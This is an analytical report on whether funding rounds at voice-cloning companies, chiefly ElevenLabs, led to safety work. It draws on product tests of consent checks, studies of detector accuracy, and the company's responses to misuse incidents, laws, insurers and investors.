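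Titles can also make a page look like safety research when it isn't. A language model would almost certainly classify *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender* as safety research, although the page announces a partnership. Voice companies publish so little that one such mistake could change a company's safety share by many percentage points.

### One company, counted several ways

Suppose a company grows from 100 employees to 600, and its safety team from 10 to 30. Most of the new employees work in sales, so the technical staff, which includes the safety team, grows only from 50 to 150. Sixty engineers outside the safety team, up from none, also spend a quarter of their time on safety, the equivalent of 15 full-time people. The number of users rises from 1 million to 12 million.

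| What the outsider counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the safety team | 10 | 30 | Triples |
| Safety team as a share of all staff | 10% | 5% | Halves |
| Safety team as a share of technical staff | 20% | 20% | None |
| All safety work, in full-time equivalents, as a share of all staff | 10% | 7.5% | Falls by a quarter |
| Users per member of the safety team | 100,000 | 400,000 | Quadruples |

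All five rows are correct. The share of technical staff best measures how the company divides its researchers and engineers between safety and other work. Users per safety worker matters more for moderation. The share of all staff, the figure Glass.ai's estimate gives, is the easiest to calculate but depends heavily on how many salespeople the company hires.

Relabelling staff would change the figures again. If the company moved 20 security engineers into the safety team, the team's share of all staff would rise to 8.3% without any new work.

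### Work that the counts miss or exaggerate

Anthropic told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function" but part of all its key teams. This is plausible, because the engineer who adds a consent check to a cloning tool probably belongs to a product team, and an outside count would miss them. But outsiders can't check how many employees work on safety without records of how people spend their time. Embedded staff may also report to a manager whose main concern is the launch date. A separate team has more formal independence, although OpenAI still disbanded its Superalignment team.

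Unpublished work distorts publication counts, and can do so in either direction. Commenters on Finke's study argued that the labs publish little of the research that makes their leading models more capable. If a lab publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 12 of its 90 capability projects, safety makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its projects. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications.

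Publication counts miss safety work that stays private. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind whom Finke knows said they found it harder than researchers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. A voice company has a particular reason to keep its work private, because a detailed account of how its detector works would help fraudsters avoid it. Its most useful research on misuse may therefore never be counted.

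Companies also publish safety papers to attract researchers and to reassure customers and regulators. The Future of Life Institute hopes to use this concern for reputation, and says its index is meant to press companies to meet higher standards. The pressure works best on things outsiders can see, so companies may publish more papers without doing more research. A lab that publishes 20 items in a year, 5 of them on safety, has a safety share of 25%. If it publishes one of those safety projects as five posts instead of one, it has 9 safety items out of 24, or 37.5%.

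Finke suggests weighting each item by its number of authors in a future version. That would give a large project more weight than a short post, but splitting work into several posts would still raise the count, because four people who sign five posts would count as twenty. Counting each author only once a year would fix this and bring the publication count closer to a count of staff.

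## What tests of voice products show

Product tests measure what a company's safety work achieves, whereas budgets, headcounts and publications measure how much effort went into it. The tester opens an account, tries to do something the company ought to prevent, and records whether it worked. This requires no access to financial records, and a company cannot improve the result by relabelling its staff. But a test does not show how much a safeguard cost, and it covers one product on one day. Linking a result to a funding round would require running the same test before and after the money arrived.

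### The Consumer Reports assessment

Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that has tested consumer products since 1936. In March 2025 it published an assessment of six voice-cloning products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). Brookman, the organisation's head of technology policy, described the test to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). The researchers picked products that were free or cheap and had different safeguards against misuse. With each one, they tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio.

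They succeeded easily with four. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The declaration may help a company justify closing an account later, but it does not stop anyone willing to lie.

Descript and Resemble AI asked for more than the other companies. Descript required speakers to record themselves reading a consent statement. Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman says that both companies required a specific phrase, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC Miami say that Resemble AI required audio recorded live. The researchers got past Resemble AI's check, although IT Brew reports that they did not find the clone "compelling". They thought a determined user could defeat Descript's check too. News stories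 therefore differ on whether four or five of the six products had weak safeguards.

A checkbox works the same way every time, so one attempt is enough to test it. The finding about the four companies is therefore solid for their products as of early 2025, even though the researchers used only one employee's voice.

ElevenLabs replied by listing its other safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, these were customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA (the user reads a text aloud) and "No-Go Voice" technology, which blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The company was also adding signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of where a file came from. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

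ElevenLabs' reply and the test result can both be true. The company already required people to complete a timed reading before offering clones on its marketplace, so it had the technology to check a speaker's consent. The researchers did not encounter this check when they made an ordinary clone for their own use, which is probably how a fraudster would use the product too.

### Earlier and later tests

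The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had tested voice products a year earlier, before the 2024 elections. Its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) covered ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed. In 240 tests, its researchers asked the tools for clips of politicians saying things they had never said, and 80% of the tests produced a convincing clip.

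Huo (2024), in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, reported that ElevenLabs blocked the researchers from cloning the voices of five American and British politicians but allowed three from continental Europe. The other five tools allowed all eight. If the researchers spread their tests evenly, each tool had 40, and ElevenLabs' blocks would account for 25 of the 48 tests that did not produce a convincing clip. ElevenLabs told Huo that it had more work to do and hoped competitors would add similar blocks. The other five companies did not respond to her.

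The two tests give a rough before-and-after comparison for ElevenLabs, which had named safety as a use of the money it raised in January 2024 and January 2025. Huo reported that in May 2024 Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a specific spoken statement before cloning a voice, and ElevenLabs did not. In March 2025 Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs still required only a ticked box. The second round was only two months old by then, but the company had held the money from the first for more than a year, and any safety work it paid for in that time had not added a spoken check.

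Speechify has had the most detailed newer test. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint about it with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in July 2026. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint after testing free and paid versions with the voices of a public figure and a private person. By then, Speechify asked users to read a script as well as tick a box. The *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the script did not stop the testers from cloning other people's voices, and that the product read out several typical scam messages without a warning, including one from a supposed grandchild in jail.

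These are an advocacy group's allegations, written to persuade regulators, and no court has tested them. A regulator could easily check the simpler ones. If they are true, Speechify had added something that looked like a consent check but did not work as one. The complaint says that Speechify never answered Consumer Reports' questions, and argues that the 2025 assessment had put the company on notice.

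Some of the other products have also changed, and the rest may have. PlayHT's maker, PlayAI, now belongs to Meta. ElevenLabs now watermarks its audio, which helps people identify a clip after it is made but does not check whether the speaker agreed. The 2025 results for Descript, Lovo and Resemble AI are more than a year and a half old and may not match what a new user would find today.

### Funding and consent checks

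The table compares the six companies' funding at the time of the 2025 assessment with their consent checks. The ElevenLabs total is the sum of its announced rounds. The others are rough sums of the rounds announced by then, and Speechify has disclosed too little for a reliable total. The last two columns show other safeguards the testers came across.

| Company | Raised by March 2025 | Consent check in the 2025 test | Payment needed to clone a voice in 2025 | Politicians' voices in the 2024 test |
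|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $281M | Ticked box | $5 | Blocked five of eight |
| Descript | about $100M | Recorded consent statement | None | Blocked none |
| PlayHT | about $20M | Ticked box | None | Blocked none |
| Resemble AI | about $12M | Live recording | $1 | Not tested |
| Lovo | under $10M | Ticked box | None | Not tested |
| Speechify | No reliable total | Ticked box | None | Blocked none |

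More funding did not mean stronger consent checks. ElevenLabs had raised nearly three times as much as Descript and over twenty times as much as Resemble AI, but its check was weaker than either company's.

Six companies would have been too few to settle the question even if the pattern had been perfect. If funding had nothing to do with safeguards, the two richest would still be the two with stronger checks one time in 15, since there are 15 ways to choose two companies out of six. The sample also does not represent the industry, because Consumer Reports deliberately picked products with a range of practices.

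The companies also serve different customers. Descript is mainly an editing program for audio and video, and many of its users clone their own voice to correct a recording. Reading out a consent statement takes them a minute. ElevenLabs also serves film studios and publishers that work with other people's voices, so a live check could mean tracking down an actor each time. The companies' checks may differ more because of their customers than because of any difference in concern for victims.

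The table shows that Resemble AI had a stronger consent check than ElevenLabs with a small fraction of the funding, so a lack of money cannot explain why ElevenLabs required only a ticked box. The main disadvantage of a consent check for a company is probably that some customers give up when they meet it. More funding does not reduce that loss, and a company that has promised its investors fast growth may be less willing to accept it.

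### What a consent test does not measure

A large company can reasonably object that a consent test measures the wrong thing. The company can scan what users generate, employ moderators, trace a harmful clip to an account and ban whoever made it. Testers who stop once they have made a clone will see none of this. The test would then understate the safety work of the companies with the most money, because staff and software for moderation cost more than a consent statement.

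Some evidence supports this objection. Only ElevenLabs blocked any politicians in 2024. According to Brookman, Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let people open an account and clone a voice with just a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged for a clone, and a payment usually gives investigators a better lead than an email address. Descript had the strongest consent check but is among the weakest by these measures. The Consumer Federation of America notes that Speechify states in its privacy policy that its employees do not monitor what users generate, whereas ElevenLabs says it uses automated scanning and human moderators.

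Consumer Reports did not ignore these safeguards. Besides a consent check, it recommended that companies:

- collect customers' credit card details, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio
- watermark what their products generate
- offer a tool that detects their own audio
- block clones of celebrities and political figures
- refuse text containing phrases common in scams, or sexual content
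- consider making clones for customers under supervision, instead of offering a do-it-yourself tool

ElevenLabs now acts, or claims to act, on each of the first five. It did least on the consent check, which would have delayed every customer who wanted a clone.

It is harder to test whether moderation works than whether a consent check exists. Suppose a company's software catches 5% of fraudulent clips and the company bans the account each time. An account would have a 77% chance of lasting through five clips, so a tester who made only a handful would probably conclude that there was no moderation. But its chance of lasting through 100 clips would be less than 1%. Moderation like this would hinder a gang that makes thousands of calls much more than someone who wants a single recording of one person. A fair test would need many clips and enough time to see which accounts the company closed.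 Companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many accounts they ban and how much harmful audio those accounts had made first.

Even if moderation works well, a ban comes after the clip exists, and perhaps after a grandparent has sent the money. Lists of blocked voices protect public figures, but the people impersonated in family-emergency scams are usually not famous. Of these safeguards, only a consent check protects an unknown person before anyone makes the clone.

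A company's safeguards also prevent less harm when its rivals' safeguards are weak. Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Huo that weak tools make all the tools more vulnerable. A fraudster whom one company turns away can go to another, and weaker products can undermine the checks at stronger ones. This adds to the collective action problem between rivals.

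### How well detection tools work

Tracing a cloned voice depends on recognising which company's software made it. When ElevenLabs released its Speech Classifier in 2023, it claimed over 99% accuracy on unmodified audio and over 90% on altered audio. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) reports an outside test on altered audio. The researchers added noise to 50 real recordings and 50 made with ElevenLabs software, and compressed the files to varying degrees. The classifier identified all 100 correctly.

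Catching all 50 clips is strong support for the 90% claim. A tool that caught only 90% of altered ElevenLabs clips would get 50 out of 50 about once in 200 tries. The result is weaker evidence of higher accuracy, since a tool that caught 97% would get all 50 more than a fifth of the time. The test did not cover unmodified audio, which should be easier to detect.

The classifier did much worse on speech that ElevenLabs had not made, misclassifying synthetic audio from Uberduck and WaveFake. The researchers' own detector averaged 95.8% on the altered clips but could also recognise other companies' voices. It may be more useful to someone who has received a suspicious call, because they seldom know which product the caller used and ElevenLabs has not delivered the wider coverage it promised.

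The 2023 result also applies to the speech models of that time and is not evidence of how well the company's newer watermark detector works.

A detector's accuracy rate can also mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, 1,000 of them fake, with a tool that is right 99% of the time on both real and fake audio. The tool catches 990 fakes but wrongly flags 9,990 real recordings, so only 9% of the flagged clips are fake. It can help an investigator who already suspects a clip, but a platform could not rely on it alone to decide which audio to delete.

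Other detectors have similar problems outside the conditions they were trained for. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 collections of fake and real audio and presents a toolkit for testing detectors across many of them. In its tests, a widely used detector's performance varied notably with the recording conditions and the way the audio had been manipulated. A company that reports one accuracy figure has usually chosen which collection to test on.

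Resemble AI sells both cloned voices and a detector for them. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tested the detector on 10,240 clips from eight voice-cloning models, with speakers from 30 US states. The study used equivalence testing, which checks whether any difference between groups is smaller than a chosen margin. It found with 99% confidence that accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across speakers' gender, age and region, and between harmless and malicious content.

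Privacy law may require phone calls to be monitored without processing what people say, and a detector that does not depend on the words could do that. But a tool that is equally accurate for everyone may still not be accurate enough, and the result covers only speakers in the United States.

Resemble AI can charge banks and telephone companies for its detector, so this kind of safety work may pay for itself without any pledge to investors. A grandparent benefits from the detector only if their telephone company buys it.

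### How well people recognise cloned voices

When no software checks a call, the listener has to recognise a fake voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested how well people do this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), using clones made with ElevenLabs. Listeners thought a clone and the real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

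In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues played listeners 80 voices, half of them real. Listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human. At those rates, a listener who heard equal numbers of cloned and real voices would be right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person passed as human 41% of the time.

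People are probably worse at recognizing fake voices in a real fraud than in an experiment, because they haven't been warned that a voice may be fake and may be frightened. But a relative knows the voice well and can ask questions, which the listeners in these experiments could not do.

Reports from the public suggest that asking questions and checking context help more than listening closely to the voice. In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people about calls that imitated someone they knew, and Brookman quotes several answers. One woman thought the caller sounded exactly like her grandson, but he used the wrong name for her and claimed to be in a state he had no reason to visit. A mother who heard what sounded like her daughter crying checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. A man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a call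 from someone posing as his nephew. The respondents were self-selected, and some of the callers may have been human impersonators, since this fraud is older than voice cloning.

It is also unclear how common the calls are. IT Brew cites a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, in which 25% said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Counting acquaintances raises the number a great deal. If everyone would hear about a scam on any of 50 friends and relatives, a victim rate of about 0.6% would produce the 25%. McAfee sells protection against scams, and its respondents had no reliable way of knowing whether a voice was synthetic. The Federal Trade Commission recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America, but that total does not separate out cloned voices.

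Better voice clones can do harm even when nobody uses them for fraud, because people who know how good the fakes are may start to doubt genuine recordings. The title of *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a large-scale study of how people perceive fake audio, refers to this concern.

ElevenLabs does much of its research to make synthetic speech sound more human. As the speech becomes more convincing, fewer people can recognise a clone by ear, and the company has to spend more on safeguards to keep harm from increasing.

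## What made voice companies add safeguards

Testers can find out which safeguards a product has, but not why the company built them. The order of events gives some evidence of the reason. New safeguards should appear in the months after a funding round if the round paid for them, and after incidents, customer demands or new laws if those forced the company to act. ElevenLabs is the easiest company to check because journalists covered its scandals as well as its rounds, but the two often came in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate.

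### The 4chan clips of January 2023

ElevenLabs announced its $2 million round in January 2023 and opened a test version of its service to the public the same month. Anyone could clone a voice for free without giving a name. On 29 January, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted clips of what sounded like celebrities making racist and violent remarks, including an imitation of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Vice first reported the clips and noticed that one post linked to ElevenLabs' service, which suggests that the company's software made the voices.

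The next day, the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and asked the public for ideas in a tweet that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. By 1 February, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), it had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts that made harmful content and release a tool to detect AI-generated audio.

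ElevenLabs introduced the payment rule almost immediately. The rule made users less anonymous and turned a free feature into a paid one. The detection tool, which earned nothing, took much longer. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported that ElevenLabs had promised it for the following week. The company released it in June, as the Speech Classifier, on the day it announced its Series A. It had committed to the tool more than four months earlier because of the clips, not because of the new investors.

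ElevenLabs also suggested stricter measures that winter, including full identity checks, manual approval of every clone, and making users read a prompt aloud instead of uploading any recording they liked. It later used a reading test for clones on its marketplace. But in March 2025, more than two years after the company suggested these measures, Consumer Reports could still make an ordinary clone by ticking a box.

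ElevenLabs probably had at least one safeguard before the 4chan scandal, since it said it had always been able to trace a clip to the account that made it. Tracing does little for the person in the clip. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) quotes the digital forensics expert Hany Farid as saying that by the time a clip is traced, "the damage is done". The Associated Press, Lajka's employer, also imitated two film actors within minutes using a free open-source model, so a paywall at one company could not have kept cloned celebrities off 4chan for long.

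### The Biden robocall of January 2024

On Saturday 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a magician from New Orleans, who used ElevenLabs to turn it into a recording in President Biden's voice. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The next evening, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to potential voters in New Hampshire, where the presidential primary was two days away. The voice told them to save their vote for November. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks.

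ElevenLabs announced its $80 million Series B on 22 January, the day after the calls. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the recording to ElevenLabs' software that week, and ElevenLabs suspended the user. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) found that the safeguards of 2023 had not helped much. The company already required a credit card from anyone cloning a voice, but this did not deter the magician. When the reporters ran the phone recording through the Speech Classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The likelihood rose to 84% after Pindrop removed the background noise and silence.

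The FCC did not punish ElevenLabs, but others faced penalties. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025, and he told the Associated Press he would not pay the fine (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Lingo's $1 million may therefore be most of the money ever paid in penalties. In a separate civil case, a judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each voter who had sued and banned him from such conduct nationwide, Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December.

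The episode therefore had few direct legal consequences for ElevenLabs, yet the company changed its product within weeks. Its rules had allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell they were parodies. The robocall already broke that rule, so the problem was enforcement. Nover reports in *Hello?* that in February the company introduced "no-go voices", a system meant to detect and block clones of certain people. The system first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs said at the time that it was also developing new ways to review and moderate content.

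By the US election in November, the company had also banned political campaigning and all imitation of candidates and elected officials, and had extended its blocked list to hundreds of people, including celebrities. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) also describes a classifier for political content and outside teams that shared intelligence about misuse. The company probably extended the list partly in response to the gaps that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in May, as well as the robocall.

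It is hard to say how much the Series B contributed. The company had named safety as one use of the money, but it almost certainly wrote that announcement before it knew of the robocall. Some of the safety work also predated both the funding round and the robocall. In an interview the week before the Bloomberg story, Staniszewski said that five of the company's 40 staff (12.5%) handled content moderation. Glass.ai later estimated that 3.4% of staff at four large labs worked on safety.

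Five moderators was still a small team for the job. ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months, and Staniszewski said that 99% of uses were positive. If the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, that would be about a year of sound, or 8,760 hours. Five people working 1,750 hours each could just about listen to it all, but only if someone else had already identified it.

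### Voice actors

Professional voice actors have more to lose from voice cloning than most people because they sell their voices, but they have less power than politicians, who can call on regulators and newspapers. In October 2023 the voice actor Allegra Clark discovered a clone of her voice in a sexually explicit scene. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) reports that ElevenLabs failed to give her a satisfactory response, but that summary was written by a machine and is weak evidence of what the company did. Scarlett Johansson, a more famous complainant, got a faster result in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice within days of her objecting that it resembled hers, although it said another actress had recorded it.

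In May 2024 the voice actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, which Consumer Reports later tested, in New York. They said they had recorded samples for anonymous clients on a freelance website, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 the judge dismissed most of their federal trademark and copyright claims but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and claims under New York laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in Delaware, alleging that the company had trained on their recordings and that two of its stock voices copied theirs. The parties later settled.

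These lawsuits concern what the companies themselves did with actors' recordings, whereas most safeguards restrict what users do. A blocklist or a watermark would not have helped Vacker. Permission and payment would answer her complaint, and ElevenLabs has built products around both. It launched its marketplace for cloned voices in January 2024, before either lawsuit, so the suits did not cause it. In September 2025 it announced a voice ID scheme with a partner called AILAS to protect actors from misuse. Later that year it opened a marketplace where companies ask for approval to use celebrity voices such as Michael Caine's (Jeffrey, *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine are licensing their voices to AI*). Because consent earns money there, ElevenLabs has a reason to protect the voices it licenses, but no comparable reason to protect someone whose voice nobody wants to buy.

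### Laws on synthetic voices

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden robocalls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. The case number shows that the FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023, so the robocalls may have sped up the ruling without being the original reason for it.

The ruling did not decide Kramer's case either. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the FCC did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the robocall law. It relied instead on rules against false caller ID, which apply whatever voice the caller uses. The ruling also binds callers and puts no duty on the company that supplies the voice. It affects ElevenLabs through its customers, since a bank that phones people with a voice agent has to follow the robocall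 rules and will want a supplier that helps it do so.

State law comes closer to regulating the companies that make the tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, against unauthorised commercial use. It also allows suits against anyone who knowingly supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. A company with many lawful customers can argue that its tool has a different primary purpose, so ElevenLabs is probably less at risk of such a suit than a website that offers only celebrity clones. Since January 2025, California has limited contracts that let employers replace a performer with a digital copy, but this does not protect the targets of scams.

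ElevenLabs has publicly supported one federal bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which the company says would hold accountable people who use AI in campaign advertisements to deceive voters. Under such a law, liability for misuse would fall on the user.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. Suppliers must also make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For ElevenLabs, which ended 2025 with about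 $350 million in annual recurring revenue, the higher figure is €15 million.

ElevenLabs launched its main marking safeguard, Google's SynthID watermark, just before the August deadline. Sood (2026) reported the launch on 26 June in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*. Lawmakers had passed the act two years earlier, so the company had ample time to start sooner. The timing fits the deadline better than it fits the February funding round. But OpenAI and NVIDIA use the same system, so ElevenLabs may simply have joined an industry standard that was cheap to adopt.

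### Customers, auditors and insurers

Buyers of voice agents can insist on safeguards before signing a contract. Large organisations supplied 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue by September 2026, and the company counted five of the world's ten largest insurers and four of the ten largest telecoms companies among its users. In April 2026 it agreed to supply voices for IBM's platform for building AI agents. InfoCom's *Η ElevenLabs και η IBM ενισχύουν την Agentic AI* (2026) lists the protections that came with the deal: compliance with payment-card security rules, a mode that keeps no customer data and supports handling American health records, and data storage within a chosen territory. Staniszewski said the agents came with the security and compliance mechanisms that businesses require.

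Companies rarely state a cause much more directly than this, though the statement comes from a sales announcement. All three protections guard the data of the business and its callers, but none would stop a stranger from cloning a voice.

Customers also want a third party to vouch for a supplier. On 11 February 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced that ElevenLabs had earned its certificate for AI agents, and that insurers would now cover the actions of voice agents built on the platform. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. As an example of an insurable loss, AIUC cites an agent giving a customer wrong information.

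AIUC sells the certificate and ElevenLabs uses it to win customers, so neither is neutral about how much it proves. Even if an agent passed all 5,000 tests, an auditor could be 95% confident only that it fails less than 0.06% of the time on tests of that kind. ElevenLabs' agents handle 15 million conversations a week, so a 0.06% failure rate would mean 9,000 failed conversations. The real number should be lower because ordinary callers are easier to handle than simulated attackers, though real attackers also invent methods that testers haven't thought of.

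The insurance may be more informative than the certificate, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. But AIUC's announcement describes coverage for businesses that deploy agents, and a family that loses its savings to a cloned voice is not a party to that contract. As the economic models predict, pressure from business customers mainly increases compliance.

Funding may have helped here, though the press releases do not describe it as safety spending. ElevenLabs said in September that it had raised its Series D to help more companies adopt its agents. If selling to banks requires certificates and data controls, some of the $500 million probably paid for them. But AIUC announced the certificate in the same month as the round, so ElevenLabs must have done at least part of the work before the money came in.

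### Investors

Lead investors can press for safety through the board as well as through the terms of a deal. Andreessen Horowitz joined ElevenLabs's board in June 2023, less than five months after the 4chan clips, and Li and colleagues explained the investment in a post that day. They praised the quality of the voices and the ease of cloning one's own from a 30-second clip, but mentioned neither the misuse nor the Speech Classifier. In September 2026 Emma Norchet of T. Rowe Price, which co-led the tender offer, praised the company's ability to improve its product quickly. She did not mention safety in the statement ElevenLabs published.

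Such statements are advertising for both the company and its investors, and an investor who had demanded more moderators in a board meeting would have no reason to announce it. Investors evidently did not think safety worth mentioning publicly, but we don't know what they said in private. The price they paid is a little more informative. ElevenLabs' valuation tripled from $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion in the year after the Biden robocall, so the scandal did not visibly put them off. By January 2025, the company had little evidence that investors would punish it for misuse.

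Investors with public money could behave differently. Poland's state development bank bought an $11 million stake in ElevenLabs in June 2026. In September, *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a fund with €1 billion from the European Commission, which also drafted the AI Act, was considering an investment. But the Polish bank's stake is about 0.1% of a company worth $11 billion, too little to influence its budget.

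### The partnership with the AI Security Institute

ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced a three-year partnership on 18 February 2026. It is the company's clearest contribution since the Speech Classifier to safety research, as distinct from safeguards such as blocked lists and watermarks. The institute's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* sets out two questions: how well people can tell an AI from a human in a live conversation, and how their trust and behaviour change depending on whom they believe they are talking to. ElevenLabs gives the researchers access to its most advanced voice models for large controlled studies, which will also examine how much information people are willing to disclose.

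Live conversations are closer to real scam calls than the recordings in earlier listening experiments, so the findings could help banks and phone companies decide what to warn people about.

The same findings could also help ElevenLabs sell its voice agents. The company reported in September that people share far more about their problems and requirements with these agents, and presented this as an advantage for businesses. A study showing that callers confide in a friendly synthetic voice would warn fraud investigators of a risk and also support that sales pitch. This doesn't make the research less useful, but it gives the company a commercial reason to take part.

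Neither partner mentioned money when announcing the project, so it is not clear who pays for the experiments. On 8 June 2026 the UK government signed a wider agreement with ElevenLabs that also covers public services and training. The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), commits the two sides to "continue and deepen" the research, but it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it reports no findings. According to The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs*, a similar agreement with OpenAI had led to no formal trials in government after eight months. That agreement concerned AI in public services, so the lack of trials is more a reason for caution about the rest of the memorandum than about the experiments.

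ElevenLabs has contributed to other research in a similar way. It helped Reality Defender in July 2024 in return for the use of detection tools, and a spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg for *Hot AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024) that the exchange involved no payment. ElevenLabs also reported taking part in research at the University of California, Berkeley, that year.

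ElevenLabs' growth seems to have led to some safety research, mostly by making the company worth studying. A government institute wants access to the models that millions of people will hear on the phone, and it would have had little reason to sign a three-year agreement with ElevenLabs in 2022, when the company had five people. ElevenLabs' contribution costs it little. If the institute's own staff design the studies and analyse the results, the research can grow considerably without any change in the company's research budget.

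### OpenAI's Voice Engine

Unlike companies that released voice cloning first and added protections afterwards, OpenAI set protections while testing its model with a small group of partners. On 29 March 2024, two months after the Biden robocall, it described Voice Engine, a model it had developed in late 2022 that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. The company said it would decide later whether to release the model widely. It suggested that any wide release should include a check that the speaker had agreed and a list of blocked voices like the one ElevenLabs had just introduced.

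A year later OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine to the public, although it used the technology for the ready-made voices in its own products. By late 2025 it was offering custom voices to approved business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker's consent. It was still harder for a member of the public to clone a voice through OpenAI than through ElevenLabs.

OpenAI was far richer than ElevenLabs and far more cautious with voice cloning, but its caution probably had less to do with wealth than with how little of its business was at stake. OpenAI earned its income from ChatGPT and its general models, so withholding one voice feature cost it few sales, while cloning was one of ElevenLabs' main attractions. OpenAI also had a much larger reputation to protect in an election year. If so, a funding round would not have made ElevenLabs any more willing to withdraw its cloning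 tool.

One company's restraint prevented little harm. While OpenAI held back Voice Engine, anyone could buy a voice clone from ElevenLabs for $5 or make one elsewhere for free. This was a collective action problem, and OpenAI could be the careful company because it lost little by holding back.

### What the order of events can show

The table puts ElevenLabs' main safeguards next to the events that came before them and the most recent funding round.

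| Safeguard | Date | Likely trigger | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details needed to clone a voice | Early February 2023 | 4chan clips, 29 January | First round, January 2023 |
| Speech Classifier | June 2023 | Promise made after the 4chan clips | Series A, same day |
| No-go voices | February 2024 | Biden robocall, 21 January | Series B, 22 January 2024 |
| Data and model access for Reality Defender | July 2024 | Biden robocall; US election ahead | Series B, six months earlier |
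| Longer blocked list, political classifier | By early November 2024 | Outside test in May; US election | Series B, over nine months earlier |
| Voice ID scheme for actors | September 2025 | Complaints and lawsuits by voice actors | Series C, eight months earlier |
| Certificate and insurance for voice agents | February 2026 | Sales to large organisations | Series D, same month |
| Inaudible watermark | June 2026 | EU duty from 2 August | Series D, four months earlier |

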